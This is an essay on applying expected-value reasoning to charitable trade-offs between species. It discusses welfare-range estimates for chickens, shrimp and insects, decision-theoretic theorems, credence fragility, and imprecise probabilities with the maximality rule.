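# Expected value under severe uncertainty and trade-offs between species

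## The choice between species and the numbers it needs

Charities, governments and private donors regularly choose between helping members of different species. The same sum of money could buy bed nets that protect people from malaria, pay for a campaign against cages for hens, make the slaughter of farmed shrimp less painful, or improve conditions on insect farms. The standard method in decision theory for choosing between options with uncertain results is to multiply the value of each possible result, good or bad, by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the largest total. Comparing options across species also requires an estimate of how much a hen, a shrimp or a fly can feel compared with a person. There is no settled estimate, and several defensible ones lead to different rankings of the options.

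The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, works through a choice between malaria nets, cage-free campaigns and a project on shrimp slaughter. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, describes a zoo manager who can afford either new logs as hiding places for ten lungfish or a heated rock for one lion. The manager may know that all eleven animals would enjoy the change, but also has to know how a lungfish's enjoyment compares with a lion's. According to the web page for *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a 2024 book by the philosopher Bob Fischer, there is no accepted method for making such comparisons, although people assume particular answers whenever they divide money between species.

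McKay and Shah (2025), in *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, estimate that farmers could slaughter almost 6 trillion chickens, fish, shrimps and insects in 2033, and that invertebrates could account for 95% of them, or nineteen for every chicken or fish. Whether the invertebrates together matter more than the chickens and fish depends on how much each animal can feel.

### Expected value, credence and welfare

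The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Clatterbuck gives the example of a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and costs $5 if it lands tails. With a fair coin, the expected value is 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × (−$5) = $2.50, which is what the bet would bring in per toss, on average, over a long run. With more outcomes the sum has more terms, p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ and so on, where each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value.

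The probabilities for a coin come from a long record of tosses. No such record exists for whether shrimp feel pain, so the calculation uses a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a shrimp campaign would do 1,000 units of good if shrimp are sentient, meaning they can have experiences that feel good or bad, and none if they are not. The campaign's expected value is 500 units for a donor with a credence of 0.5 in shrimp sentience, and 10 units for a donor with a credence of 0.01. The second donor's credence is about the lowest considered reasonable by researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that has published the most widely used figures in this area. They see no good argument for a credence below 0.01 that the farmed invertebrates they studied are sentient, or below 0.3 for pigs, chickens, carp and salmon.

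The thousand units in that example also depend on how much a shrimp can feel if it is sentient. Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, complains that people who favour helping small animals tend to argue only from the evidence that they are sentient and their enormous numbers. He points out that someone could be certain that shrimp feel pain and still think they feel it too faintly for their numbers to make up for it. He does not hold that view himself, and he thinks that people who favour helping larger animals need to justify their position just as much.

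The missing quantity is called the welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a time, usually given as a fraction of the human range. A welfare range of 0.5 means, roughly, that the animal's best and worst experiences are half as intense as a person's. Browning describes the problem it is meant to solve. Welfare scientists can use an individual animal's behaviour and physiology to place it on its own scale, from the worst it can feel to the best. But no one has a formula for converting between the scales of a lion and a lungfish, as there is for centimetres and inches. Estimating the two welfare ranges is an attempt to supply one.

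A moral weight converts a change in one species' welfare into units of another's. It can differ from the welfare range, because a person may think that equal suffering counts for less in a chicken than in a human. Rethink Priorities treats the two as equivalent by assuming hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of experiences that feel good or bad, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Someone who rejects unitarianism would discount the published figures further. Rethink Priorities argues that rejecting hedonism might cut them by about two thirds but not by much more, since pleasure and suffering also matter a great deal on most other theories of welfare.

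Welfare ranges also describe intensity at a moment, so a chicken range of about a third does not make three chickens equal to one person. To compare whole lives, Rethink Priorities multiplies the range by the lifespan. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives 10 years has one sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives 80. Donors usually want to know how much suffering a reform prevents each year, and the range is enough for that.

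### A cage-free campaign in human health units

Health economists measure the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is the loss of one year of full health, through illness or early death, and donors can compare health programmes by what each one spends to avert a DALY. Fischer (2024), in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted*, addresses effective altruists, people who want their charitable money to do as much good as possible, and proposes putting gains to animals into the same unit so that they can stand in the same ranking. Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with a campaign that moves hens from conventional cages to cage-free barns:

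1. Set the human welfare range at 100 points, from −50 to 50, with 0 as the neutral point. The top of the scale is the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably well below the most intense pleasure a person could feel.
2. Suppose that a chicken's range is 10% of the human one. On the human scale it runs from −5 to 5.
3. Suppose that a hen in a conventional cage spends the year, on average, halfway down the negative half of its range. That puts it at −2.5.
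4. Suppose that a cage-free hen is only a quarter of the way down, at −1.25. The reform is then worth 1.25 points per hen for each year.
5. Averting one DALY is worth the distance from neutral to full health for a year, which is 50 points. The gain per hen is 1.25 ÷ 50 = 0.025 DALYs a year.

Multiplying 10% × 25% = 2.5% is a shorter way to get the same answer. (The copy of the calculation on the Rethink Priorities website has 2.25% at this step, an error that does not affect the final 0.025.) Keeping forty hens out of cages for a year would therefore be worth one year of healthy human life.

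All of the inputs are suppositions. The 10% is a round number chosen for the arithmetic. "Half" and "a quarter" are more problematic than they look, because the standard tools for assessing animal welfare only rank conditions, as Fischer explains in *Beyond ordinal scales*. These tools can support the claim that a cage is worse than a barn, but they don't measure how much worse.

The calculation also assumes that both ranges are symmetrical around neutral. Rethink Priorities tries ranges of 0 to 100 for humans and −9 to 1 for chickens, which keeps the chicken range at 10% of the human one. It says the same reform would then avert 0.225 DALYs per hen, nine times as much as before, but its numbers give 0.0225, slightly less than in the symmetrical case. A quarter of the chicken's negative range is now 2.25 points, and a year of full human health is worth 100. The result barely changes because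 the chicken's negative range has nearly doubled while the human's positive range has doubled. If humans stay at −50 to 50 and only the chicken range changes, the gain is 2.25 ÷ 50 = 0.045. The shape of the ranges can therefore matter, but here only by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about their width.

### The published welfare ranges

To replace the 10% with an estimate, Rethink Priorities reviewed the scientific literature on eleven farmed species for traits that might go with more intense experience, and ran the results through several models. The result for each species is a range of values. The researchers judge that there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below the 5th percentile, a 50% chance that it is below the 50th (the median), and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th. Results for six of the eleven species are given below, as fractions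 of the human range.

| Animal | Median (50th percentile) | Low end (5th) | High end (95th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 | 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 | 0.073 |

The estimates in the shrimp row range from no feeling to more than a human's. Figures above 1 are possible because the researchers allowed for the chance that some animals experience more in each second than people do.

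If the cage-free calculation uses the chicken row and keeps "half" and "a quarter" as they were, the median gives 0.332 × 0.25 = 0.083 DALYs per hen per year, so twelve hens, rather than forty, are worth a year of healthy human life. The number is 2,000 hens at the 5th percentile and fewer than five at the 95th. This range is for one of the better-studied animals in the table.

These figures already include the probability of sentience. The researchers estimated how much each animal could feel if it is sentient, then adjusted for the chance that it is not, so multiplying by the probability of sentience again would count the same doubt twice. This mistake lowers the figures most for small animals. In the technical report behind the figures, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Laura Duffy puts the probability of sentience at 0.876 for chickens and 0.294 for black soldier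 flies, so double counting would cut the chicken's figure by about an eighth and the fly's by more than two thirds.

Another problem is that the first column of figures gives medians, while expected value calls for means. The two are nearly equal for chickens, but the mean for shrimp is much higher because a small chance of a very large welfare range raises it without changing the median. In a version of the estimates that also accounts for neuron counts, Duffy's report gives shrimp a median of 0.029 and a mean of 0.19, more than six times as high.

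The researchers call the numbers placeholders. Fischer, who led the project, later wrote that the team now stands behind only what it published in the 2024 book. He was replying to Vasco Grilo, a frequent critic of the estimates, under Grilo's post *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*. He added that he too is sceptical of the precise values and would rather people used the orders of magnitude. The book's figures for the smaller animals are far higher than those in the table, but many cost-effectiveness estimates have used the table.

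### Known odds, unknown odds and missing outcomes

With a fair coin, the earlier bet is risky, but the bettor knows the odds. Pat, a character in Clatterbuck's example, has no idea how the coin is weighted and thinks the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. If that probability is p, the bet is worth 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5 dollars. This is positive when p is above one third and negative when p is below it, and Pat has no evidence about which side of one third p is on. Uncertainty is severe when the evidence does not single out one probability, or one value, for what matters to the choice. A lottery ticket with a known one-in-ten-million chance of winning is a very risky purchase, but it involves no severe uncertainty.

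Like Pat, someone choosing between species may be unsure about probabilities, among other things. In the same discussion, Clatterbuck says she would entertain credences in chicken sentience from about 0.75 to 1, but in shrimp sentience from about 0.05 to 0.75. Her highest figure for chickens is a third more than her lowest, while for shrimp it is fifteen times the lowest.

The values can also be uncertain, even when the probabilities are not. Two people may agree that chickens and shrimp are certainly sentient, and on how many of each a campaign will reach, but still disagree about what the result is worth because they hold different views of the animals' welfare ranges. One can express this uncertainty as probabilities by giving a credence to each of several hypotheses about the range ("a shrimp's is 0.03 of a human's", "it is 0.3"), which is in effect what the percentiles in the table do.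 But the credences need their own justification, and people disagree about whether there is one. Derek Shiller, in a reply to Buhler, says that without a theory of how neurons produce welfare, it is unreasonable to be confident that simpler brains have much smaller ranges, and that a reasonable probability of a sizeable range is a fair place to start. Buhler would start from a spread of values with no precise credences over it, and accepts that this gives no guidance on its own.

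The result also depends on which outcomes are counted. A campaign for chickens changes how much feed farmers buy, which changes how much land is used for crops and therefore how many insects and other arthropods live on it. In *Chicken welfare reforms may be beneficial or harmful*, Grilo estimates that reforms for broilers (chickens raised for meat) remove 650,000 years of arthropod life for each year of broiler life. He assumes that an average year of arthropod life is equivalent in size to 0.00005 healthy human years, but he does not know whether its value is positive or negative. The side effect is therefore a benefit or harm of 32.5 healthy human years per chicken per year, compared with a gain of 0.025 for the hen in the cage-free calculation. Grilo's inputs are guesses and could be several orders of magnitude too high, but a cost-effectiveness estimate that leaves out wild insects treats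 the effect on them as exactly zero, which is also a guess.

### The chicken–insect case

In a simple example, two campaigns cost the same, one helps chickens and the other helps farmed insects, and the only number in doubt is the ratio of a chicken's welfare range to an insect's. The campaigns do equal good if the ratio is 8.5. The chicken campaign does more good if the ratio is higher, and the insect campaign does more if it is lower.

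The break-even ratio of 8.5 is Buhler's reading of assumptions that Clatterbuck made in 2025 about welfare ranges and about the cost-effectiveness of helping different farmed animals. It depends more on the campaigns than on the animals. A campaign's value is the number of animal-years it reaches, times the share of its welfare range that each animal gains, times the width of that range. If a chicken's range is 8.5 times as wide as an insect's, the two campaigns are equally valuable when the product of the first two factors is 8.5 times as large for the insect campaign. For instance, the insect campaign might reach 8.5 times as many animal-years with the same proportional improvement. If a dollar reached twice as many insects, the break-even ratio would be 17, and if each insect's improvement were half as large, it would be 4.25. The 8.5 is therefore no more reliable than the estimates of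 cost and effect behind it, and the example holds it fixed so that the welfare ranges can be examined alone.

Now take two hypotheses: that a chicken's range is 4 times an insect's, and that it is 40 times. Both are invented for illustration, and no one has proposed them as estimates. Fix the value of the insect campaign at 1. The chicken campaign is then worth 4 ÷ 8.5 = 0.47 on the first hypothesis and 40 ÷ 8.5 = 4.71 on the second. (Fixing the chicken campaign at 1 would express the same two comparisons, though the choice of unit starts to matter once someone averages across them.)

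The invented ratios are not far-fetched. The published figures fall on both sides of 8.5 as well, depending on which insect stands for "an insect" and which summary of the spread one uses:

| Where the ratio comes from | Chicken range ÷ insect range | Chicken campaign, if the insect campaign is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, low | 4 | 0.47 |
| Invented, high | 40 | 4.71 |
| Rethink Priorities, medians, bees | 4.7 | 0.55 |
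| Rethink Priorities, medians, black soldier flies | 25.5 | 3.00 |
| Duffy, means, black soldier flies | 7.4 | 0.87 |
| Duffy, means, silkworms | 18.1 | 2.13 |

For the same fly, the chicken campaign comes out ahead three to one on the median, while the insect campaign comes out slightly ahead on the mean. Expected value uses the mean, so the insect campaign should win on these numbers, but a small change to any input would erase its lead. Using orders of magnitude, as Fischer advises, does not help, since 8.5 is almost exactly one order of magnitude.

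It is also unclear which row applies to farmed black soldier flies, which are slaughtered as larvae. According to Duffy, whom Grilo quotes in his post on microorganisms, Fischer saw adult insects as the outer limit of the method and included silkworms, which are juveniles, to see what the model implied, not because he thought it really applied to them. The figure for adult flies may therefore be too high for larvae, and the figure for silkworms comes from using the model beyond its intended limit.

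The published ratios include doubt about sentience. Buhler, however, uses the 8.5 to show that the problem remains even for someone who takes every animal involved to be sentient, and such a person should remove that doubt from the ratios. Dividing Duffy's means by her probabilities of sentience gives a welfare range of about 0.37 for chickens and 0.15 for black soldier flies. The ratio then falls to about 2.5, and the chicken campaign is worth 0.29 times as much as the insect one.

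## The case for acting on one best estimate

By the published figures, the chicken campaign is worth anywhere from 0.29 to 3 times as much as the insect campaign. People who favour acting on one best estimate start from the fact that a donor who can afford only one campaign still has to choose, since giving to neither and waiting for better science are also choices. A donor who funds the chickens acts as if a chicken's welfare range were at least 8.5 times an insect's, and one who funds the insects acts as if it were less. Since either choice implies a view of this ratio, it seems better to think about the ratio first, settle on the most reasonable value, and use the same value next time.

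### What the theorems assume

Two famous theorems support the idea that a consistent person acts on one set of numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof of the first in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns a person choosing between lotteries with known odds, and it assumes four things about that person's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good.
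- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, provided that the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases.

These conditions are enough to construct a scale. The worst outcome gets a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. For any outcome in between, continuity ensures that there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. That p is the outcome's value, which economists call its utility. Independence then allows every outcome in a lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance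 of getting the best outcome. That chance is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average.

Nobody knows the odds that shrimp feel pain, so the second theorem matters more here. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage described each option only by its outcome in every possible state of the world, without assigning probabilities to the states. He kept completeness and transitivity and added conditions of his own. Under the best known, the sure-thing principle, states in which two options lead to the same result should make no difference to the choice between them. Savage proved that a person who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had one probability for every state and one utility for every outcome, and took the option with the highest expected utility. The probabilities can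 be inferred from the person's choices. For example, someone who would rather win $100 if shrimp are sentient than if a fair coin lands heads has a credence above 0.5 in shrimp sentience.

The theorems don't settle which probabilities to have or how utility grows with welfare. Someone almost sure that chickens feel nothing can be as consistent as someone sure that they have feelings. Someone who thinks that helping two thousand hens is less than twice as good as helping one thousand can also satisfy every condition. Adding up welfare weighted by probability therefore needs the further premise that each unit of welfare counts the same, however many there are.

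Of the theorems' assumptions, someone torn between chickens and insects is most likely to reject completeness, which says that a person either prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. An example from the philosopher Caspar Hare comes up in the discussion of *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a recent defence of best guesses. A person has no preference between an alpine holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either one does not create a preference. If the person found the two equally good, they would prefer whichever came with the extra $20, so their attitude violates completeness. Economists have proved versions of both theorems without completeness, in which the person ends up with a set of weightings rather than one.

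Hare thinks such a person can still have reason to choose one option. Suppose the two tickets are in closed bags, nobody knows which ticket is in which bag, and the right-hand bag also holds $20. He argues that the person should take the right-hand bag, even though they know they would have no preference once both bags were open.

Defenders of completeness often reply that a donor has to choose anyway. That is too quick, because a student who has to tick one of four wrong answers will tick one without thinking it any better than the rest. A series of choices makes a stronger argument than a single forced one. Suppose a charity twice chooses between two offers that cost the same. In March it can help one hen or twenty flies, and it helps the hen. In June it can help one hen or five flies, and it helps the flies. It has now helped one hen and five flies, when the opposite choice each time would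 have helped one hen and twenty flies. Nobody needs to know how much a fly feels to see that this is worse, as long as the help does flies any good at all. The charity would have avoided the loss by sticking to one exchange rate between hens and flies, whatever the rate was. (The philosopher Adam Elga uses a series of bets to make a related case against imprecise credences.)

### Putting doubt about animals into the sum

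Someone who accepts a single set of credences can treat uncertainty about animals like uncertainty about a coin toss. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed multiplying the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were, and treating the being as having that much value. The mean estimate of 0.044 for black soldier flies in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* follows the same pattern, with a 0.294 probability of sentience multiplied by a welfare range of about 0.15.

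Under Sebo's rule, large numbers can make up for small probabilities. In McKay and Shah's forecast for 2033, farmers slaughter nineteen invertebrates for every chicken or fish. If all nineteen were shrimp, Duffy's mean estimates would give them a total of 3.6 human welfare ranges (19 × 0.19), against 0.33 for one chicken. Duffy had no separate probability of sentience for shrimp, so she used the starting estimate for crabs, which averages 0.434. Since that is below one half, someone who thinks shrimp probably feel nothing could still have good reason to put them first.

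Doubt about the welfare range enters the calculation in the same way. In the chicken–insect case, the chicken campaign is worth 0.47 if the ratio is 4 and 4.71 if it is 40, against 1 for the insect campaign. A donor with equal credence in the two ratios calculates 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.5 × 4.71 = 2.59 and funds the chicken campaign. The chicken campaign has the higher expected value whenever the credence in 40 is above one eighth. These figures take the insect campaign as the fixed unit. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* explains how a different unit can give a different average.

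### Why half and half?

The usual justification for equal credences is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when no reason favours one over another. This works well for a die, whose six faces are physically alike. The philosopher Hilary Greaves also relies on it for the remote effects of small acts. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb has the same result.

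The two hypotheses about chickens and insects do not match each other in this way, so the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. One could split the low hypothesis, a ratio of 4, into seven hypotheses with ratios of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which still average 4. A donor who gives equal credence to these seven and to a ratio of 40 gets an average of 68 ÷ 8 = 8.5, and the two campaigns tie.

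Treating the ratio as a continuous quantity does not help. Suppose it lies between 4 and 40, with no reason to favour any part of that interval. One person might spread the probability evenly over the ratio itself. Another might spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a ratio between 5 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 20. A third might express the insect's range as a fraction of the chicken's and spread the probability evenly from 1/40 to 1/4.

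| Quantity over which the probability is even | Chance that the chicken campaign does more good | Average value of the chicken campaign, if the insect campaign is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken range ÷ insect range | 88% | 2.59 |
| Order of magnitude of that ratio | 67% | 1.84 |
| Insect range ÷ chicken range | 41% | 1.20 |

All three people have applied the principle correctly. On the third approach, the chicken campaign is more likely than not to be the worse choice, but its average is still higher because the largest ratios are so large. A commenter on Buhler's post accepts that people might start from equal credences, but argues that conflicting evidence should then move them towards suspending judgement.

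### Fragile credences

A defender of best estimates can rely on judgement instead of the principle of indifference. Lewis (2023) does this for a related problem in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. Greaves and another philosopher, Andreas Mogensen, have suggested that the long-run effects of giving to a malaria charity are too uncertain for precise probabilities. Lewis agrees that the uncertainty is profound. But someone who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70% usually also has a sense that one of these is more reasonable. Lewis would rather combine such impressions into one rough distribution than leave them out.

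Lewis thinks the roughness of an estimate matters for how long to keep thinking. A credence is resilient if further thought or evidence would probably not move it, and fragile if it would. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads is resilient. Lewis's credence that economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future is fragile, because he would expect it to shift whether he spent an hour, a week or a decade on the question. Fragility is a reason to investigate, at least where investigating can help. But once the time for thinking runs out, a fragile credence is still the best guide available. Lewis says that if he were forced to give the money to one charity or the other, he shouldn't flip a coin.

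The fragility of a credence makes no difference to the choice itself. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.5 in a ratio of 40 and 0.5 in a ratio of 4, so the average ratio is 22. The donor thinks a month of reading is equally likely to move the credence in 40 to 0.3 or to 0.7, which would make the average ratio 14.8 or 29.2. The average of those two figures is still 22. A donor who expected the reading to raise the credence on balance should have raised it already.

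Lewis uses his own forecasting record as evidence that rough guesses are worth something. In December 2017 the website Good Judgment Open asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew little about politics in most of the 27 countries, did no research, and answered 10%. None did, so his Brier score, a measure of forecasting error where 0 is perfect, was 0.02. Over all his forecasts he averaged about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions.

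Lewis's figure of 0.02 for a 10% forecast of something that doesn't happen implies that his score adds the error on "no" to the error on "yes". Answering 50% to everything scores 0.5 on that version, and both he and the median forecaster did much better. A reader objected that a constant 50% scores 0.25, which would beat the median forecaster, but that is the result on a version that counts only one of the two errors, where the 10% forecast would score 0.01.

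So hurried guesses about unclear questions can beat chance. This is weaker support for guesses about welfare ranges, because forecasters find out when they were wrong, and no one has ever found out whether a guess about a chicken's welfare range was right. When there were rumours in 2019 that the White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, might lose his job, forecasters had no formula for whether his chance of losing it had risen from 10% to 11% or to 67%, but they only had to wait until the end of the year to learn what happened. Lewis concedes a similar point about long-run effects, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

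Researchers do state credences about welfare ranges. Assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient, Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* gives a credence of 0.6 that all the invertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of 100 of those of the farmed vertebrates. Both ratios in the chicken–insect case fall within that factor, so a donor would need a much finer judgement to choose between the campaigns.

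Grilo defends precise expectations by comparing welfare with mass. Two rocks of about a kilogram might differ by a millionth of a kilogram. Ten thousand years ago nobody could have told which was heavier, and any guess would have been arbitrary, but the rocks had definite masses, and modern balances can detect a difference a hundred times smaller. Grilo thinks the same is true of two actions whose effects on welfare nobody can yet tell apart. Until better evidence arrives, he would take the mean of two probability distributions that seem equally plausible. He would treat the two rocks as having practically the same expected mass.

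Anthony DiGiovanni, who argued the other side of that exchange, replied that the rocks' masses are definite but the expectations only describe someone's beliefs. He has a point, because even if an exact welfare range existed, that wouldn't by itself give anyone an exact belief about it. The comparison also assumes that there is an exact fact to discover, but Michael St. Jules, who has written a good deal about comparing welfare, thinks that comparisons between very different brains may be vague, with no exact answer. And picking the wrong rock is a mistake of one milligram, while in the chicken–insect case the campaign the donor turns down could be nearly five times as good as the one they fund.

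*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* gives a different answer to the charge that any precise number is arbitrary. It distinguishes how to arrive at a credence from which credence the evidence best supports. The second question can have an exact answer even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. Philosophers likewise hold views even though philosophy has no general method for reaching true answers. It is therefore coherent to believe there is a correct credence for the ratio of 40, though a donor still has to judge whether that credence is above one eighth.

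### Means, medians and long tails

When a welfare range is given as a distribution, an expected value calculation needs the mean. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a donor thinks there is a 51% chance that shrimp feel nothing and a 49% chance that their welfare range is 0.5. The median is 0, so a donor who used it would treat a painful slaughter method as harmless. The mean is 0.245, which weights the possibility of pain by the donor's own credence in it.

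The choice between median and mean matters most for shrimp, because a long upper tail pulls their mean (0.19 in Duffy's version with neuron counts) far above their median (0.029). The 95th percentile is 1.095, so the top twentieth of the distribution contributes at least 0.05 × 1.095 = 0.055 to the mean, more than a quarter of it. The bottom half contributes less than 0.015. Switching from medians to means raises the shrimp estimate from about one eleventh of the chicken estimate to more than half of it.

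Part of this tail comes from a single model, the undiluted experiences model, on which animals with simpler minds may suffer more intensely because they cannot dampen a bad experience by putting it in context. This model tends to produce welfare ranges above the human one. It is one of eight models Rethink Priorities simulated of how an animal's traits relate to its welfare range. Rethink Priorities gave each of the eight the same probability of being correct, and for this version added neuron counts as a ninth. The equal probabilities apply the principle of indifference, and the result depends on how many models the researchers happened to include. Fischer's 2024 book instead gives 60% weight to a simple additive model, 30% to a neurophysiological one and 10% to one on which all sentient animals have equal ranges.

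Fischer and Duffy have both recommended the medians over the means. Fischer is concerned that extreme values skew the means. Duffy, replying to a question from Grilo, explained that the distributions reflect doubt about which model is correct, but not doubt about whether each model's formula is any good or about the method as a whole. She thinks that including these further doubts would reduce the influence of the high means, which result partly from the undiluted experiences model. She describes the median as a quick way to allow for this, and admits that it is not very rigorous.

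Her worry about the models is reasonable, but the median is a strange choice for anyone who wants to maximise expected value. If the extreme figures are less likely than the simulation implies, the direct solution is to lower their probability and take the mean of the corrected distribution. Using the median shrinks the shrimp's figure by the same factor whether the tail comes from a doubtful model or from solid evidence. Grilo suggests combining the models using the geometric mean of their odds, and then taking the mean of the resulting distribution. If one model gives a 50% probability that a welfare range is below 0.2 and another gives 90%, the odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. Their geometric mean is 3 to 1, or 75%, whereas averaging the two percentages gives 70%.

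Grilo, who defends precise expectations, gives a good example of how averaging over models can go wrong. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the correct exponent is −2. Suppose seven-year-olds are asked to choose between −2, −20 and −200. If 60% pick the right answer and 20% pick each of the others, the average is −45.2. He concludes that the children don't know, and that an average of their answers is worthless. He fears that the weights on models of welfare may be no better, and would replace the fixed weights with probability distributions. But this would not change an expected value as long as doubt about the weights is independent of doubt about what the models predict, because an uncertain weight averages out to a single weight. Measurements of falling objects or planets would quickly rule out an exponent of −45. No measurement can yet rule out the shrimp's 0.19, so a donor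 who uses the mean has to decide how much credence the undiluted experiences model deserves.

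## Sets of probabilities and the maximality rule

A donor who uses the published mean for shrimp has to assign a probability to the undiluted experiences model. Rethink Priorities chose one ninth, but someone who preferred a twentieth or a fifth could cite the same scientific literature. Some philosophers conclude that the donor should keep every probability assignment that the evidence leaves open instead of looking for the right one. They call this collection a credal set, and a person whose set has more than one member has imprecise credences.

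Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues against credal sets but helpfully compares them to a committee that decides only by unanimous vote, where each member has a complete set of precise credences. If every member puts the probability that shrimp feel pain above 0.5, a person with that credal set thinks it more likely than not that they do. If some members say 0.2 and others 0.8, the person has no view on whether it is more likely than not.

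### The case against a single number

Suppose a friend tells you that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, expects most people to find this silly. He thinks that anyone who does has already accepted that beliefs can be too precise, and that the only remaining question is how precise they should be in a given case. This inference is a little hasty, since the answer may be silly only because no human brain can tell 0.50496847 from 0.50496848. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce make the stronger claim that even someone with unlimited powers of calculation should often have no precise credence, because the evidence does not support one.

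*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two cases. In the first, a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern in the results, and a credence of about 0.83 in heads is clearly right. In the second, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing about these three objects seems to favour a credence of 0.44 over 0.21 or 0.78 that the next object will be toothpaste.

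Any single answer about the bag is arbitrary, and Joyce adds that it is also too informative. His example is a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Most people would give heads a probability of 0.5, but a complete probability assignment also determines what to expect from later tosses. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over all possible biases starts at 0.5, must move to two thirds after one head, and must consider a hundred heads in a hundred tosses exactly as likely as fifty. Someone whose credence is concentrated around a fair coin also starts at 0.5 but hardly moves after one head. Without knowing more about the factory, we have no reason to expect one pattern over the other. Joyce would therefore use a set of probabilities that includes every chance of heads the evidence allows, possibly everything from 0 to 1.

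Not knowing the odds doesn't always make a credence imprecise. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) repeats another of Joyce's examples, in which someone draws a coin at random from an urn. For every coin biased towards heads, the urn contains another equally biased towards tails. The drawn coin could have any bias, but the right credence in heads is exactly 0.5 because the urn is known to be symmetrical.

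In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) state the general principle that a probability assignment belongs in the credal set if it is compatible with the person's evidence, though they admit that compatibility is hard to define. Only one assignment is compatible with the evidence about the fair coin, while a great many are compatible with the evidence about the bag of toothpaste.

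### Symmetrical ignorance and conflicting reasons

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves asks when ignorance about an action's effects leaves a person unable to compare it with the alternatives. Her example of helping an old lady at the roadside is an easy case, although the effects are vast. Stopping to help delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and those children affect everyone after them. Greaves points out that these effects almost certainly don't cancel out. Similarly, a walker who takes 10,000 steps, each forwards or backwards at random, ends up about eighty steps from the start on average, and that average distance grows with the number of steps.

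Helping an old lady across the road could lead to the birth of a future dictator, but it could just as plausibly prevent one, so these possibilities cancel out in the expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless, because the visible benefit to the old lady still determines whether helping her is better.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to think one action would have much better remote effects, other reasons to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out bed nets. Saving children's lives affects population size, both directly and by changing how many children parents choose to have. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these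 arguments do not mirror each other, so symmetry gives no reason for equal credences.

Greaves was writing about remote effects, but her description seems to fit welfare ranges too. An insect has far fewer neurons than a chicken, which is some reason to think that it feels much less. On the undiluted experiences model, however, simpler minds may suffer more intensely. These considerations are not symmetrical, so a donor cannot assume that they cancel out, and there is no agreed scale on which to weigh them. The donor can still judge which is stronger, and people who act on best estimates would ask the donor to do so.

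In the later parts of her paper, Greaves tentatively explores imprecise credences as a model of complex cluelessness, and grants that the sceptic who tells everyone to settle on some precise credences may be right. She also notes that decisions about choosing a degree course, taking a job or giving up caffeine often have the same structure, with good reasons on both sides and no formula for weighing them, yet most people make them without much distress. This may show that donors worry too much. It is weaker evidence against imprecise credences, because a person can choose a job calmly without thinking it better than the one they turned down.

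### A ranking on every assignment

Once a person has several probability assignments, an option has several expected values, and "choose the highest" no longer picks out one option. Write P for the credal set and E_p(A) for the expected value of option A on assignment p. The maximality rule has two parts:

- A ranks above B if and only if E_p(A) > E_p(B) for every p in P.
- A person may choose an option if and only if no available alternative ranks above it.

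If P has only one member, this is ordinary maximisation of expected value. If the members of P disagree about which of A and B has the higher expected value, neither option ranks above the other. The two are equally good only if their expected values are the same on every probability assignment in P.

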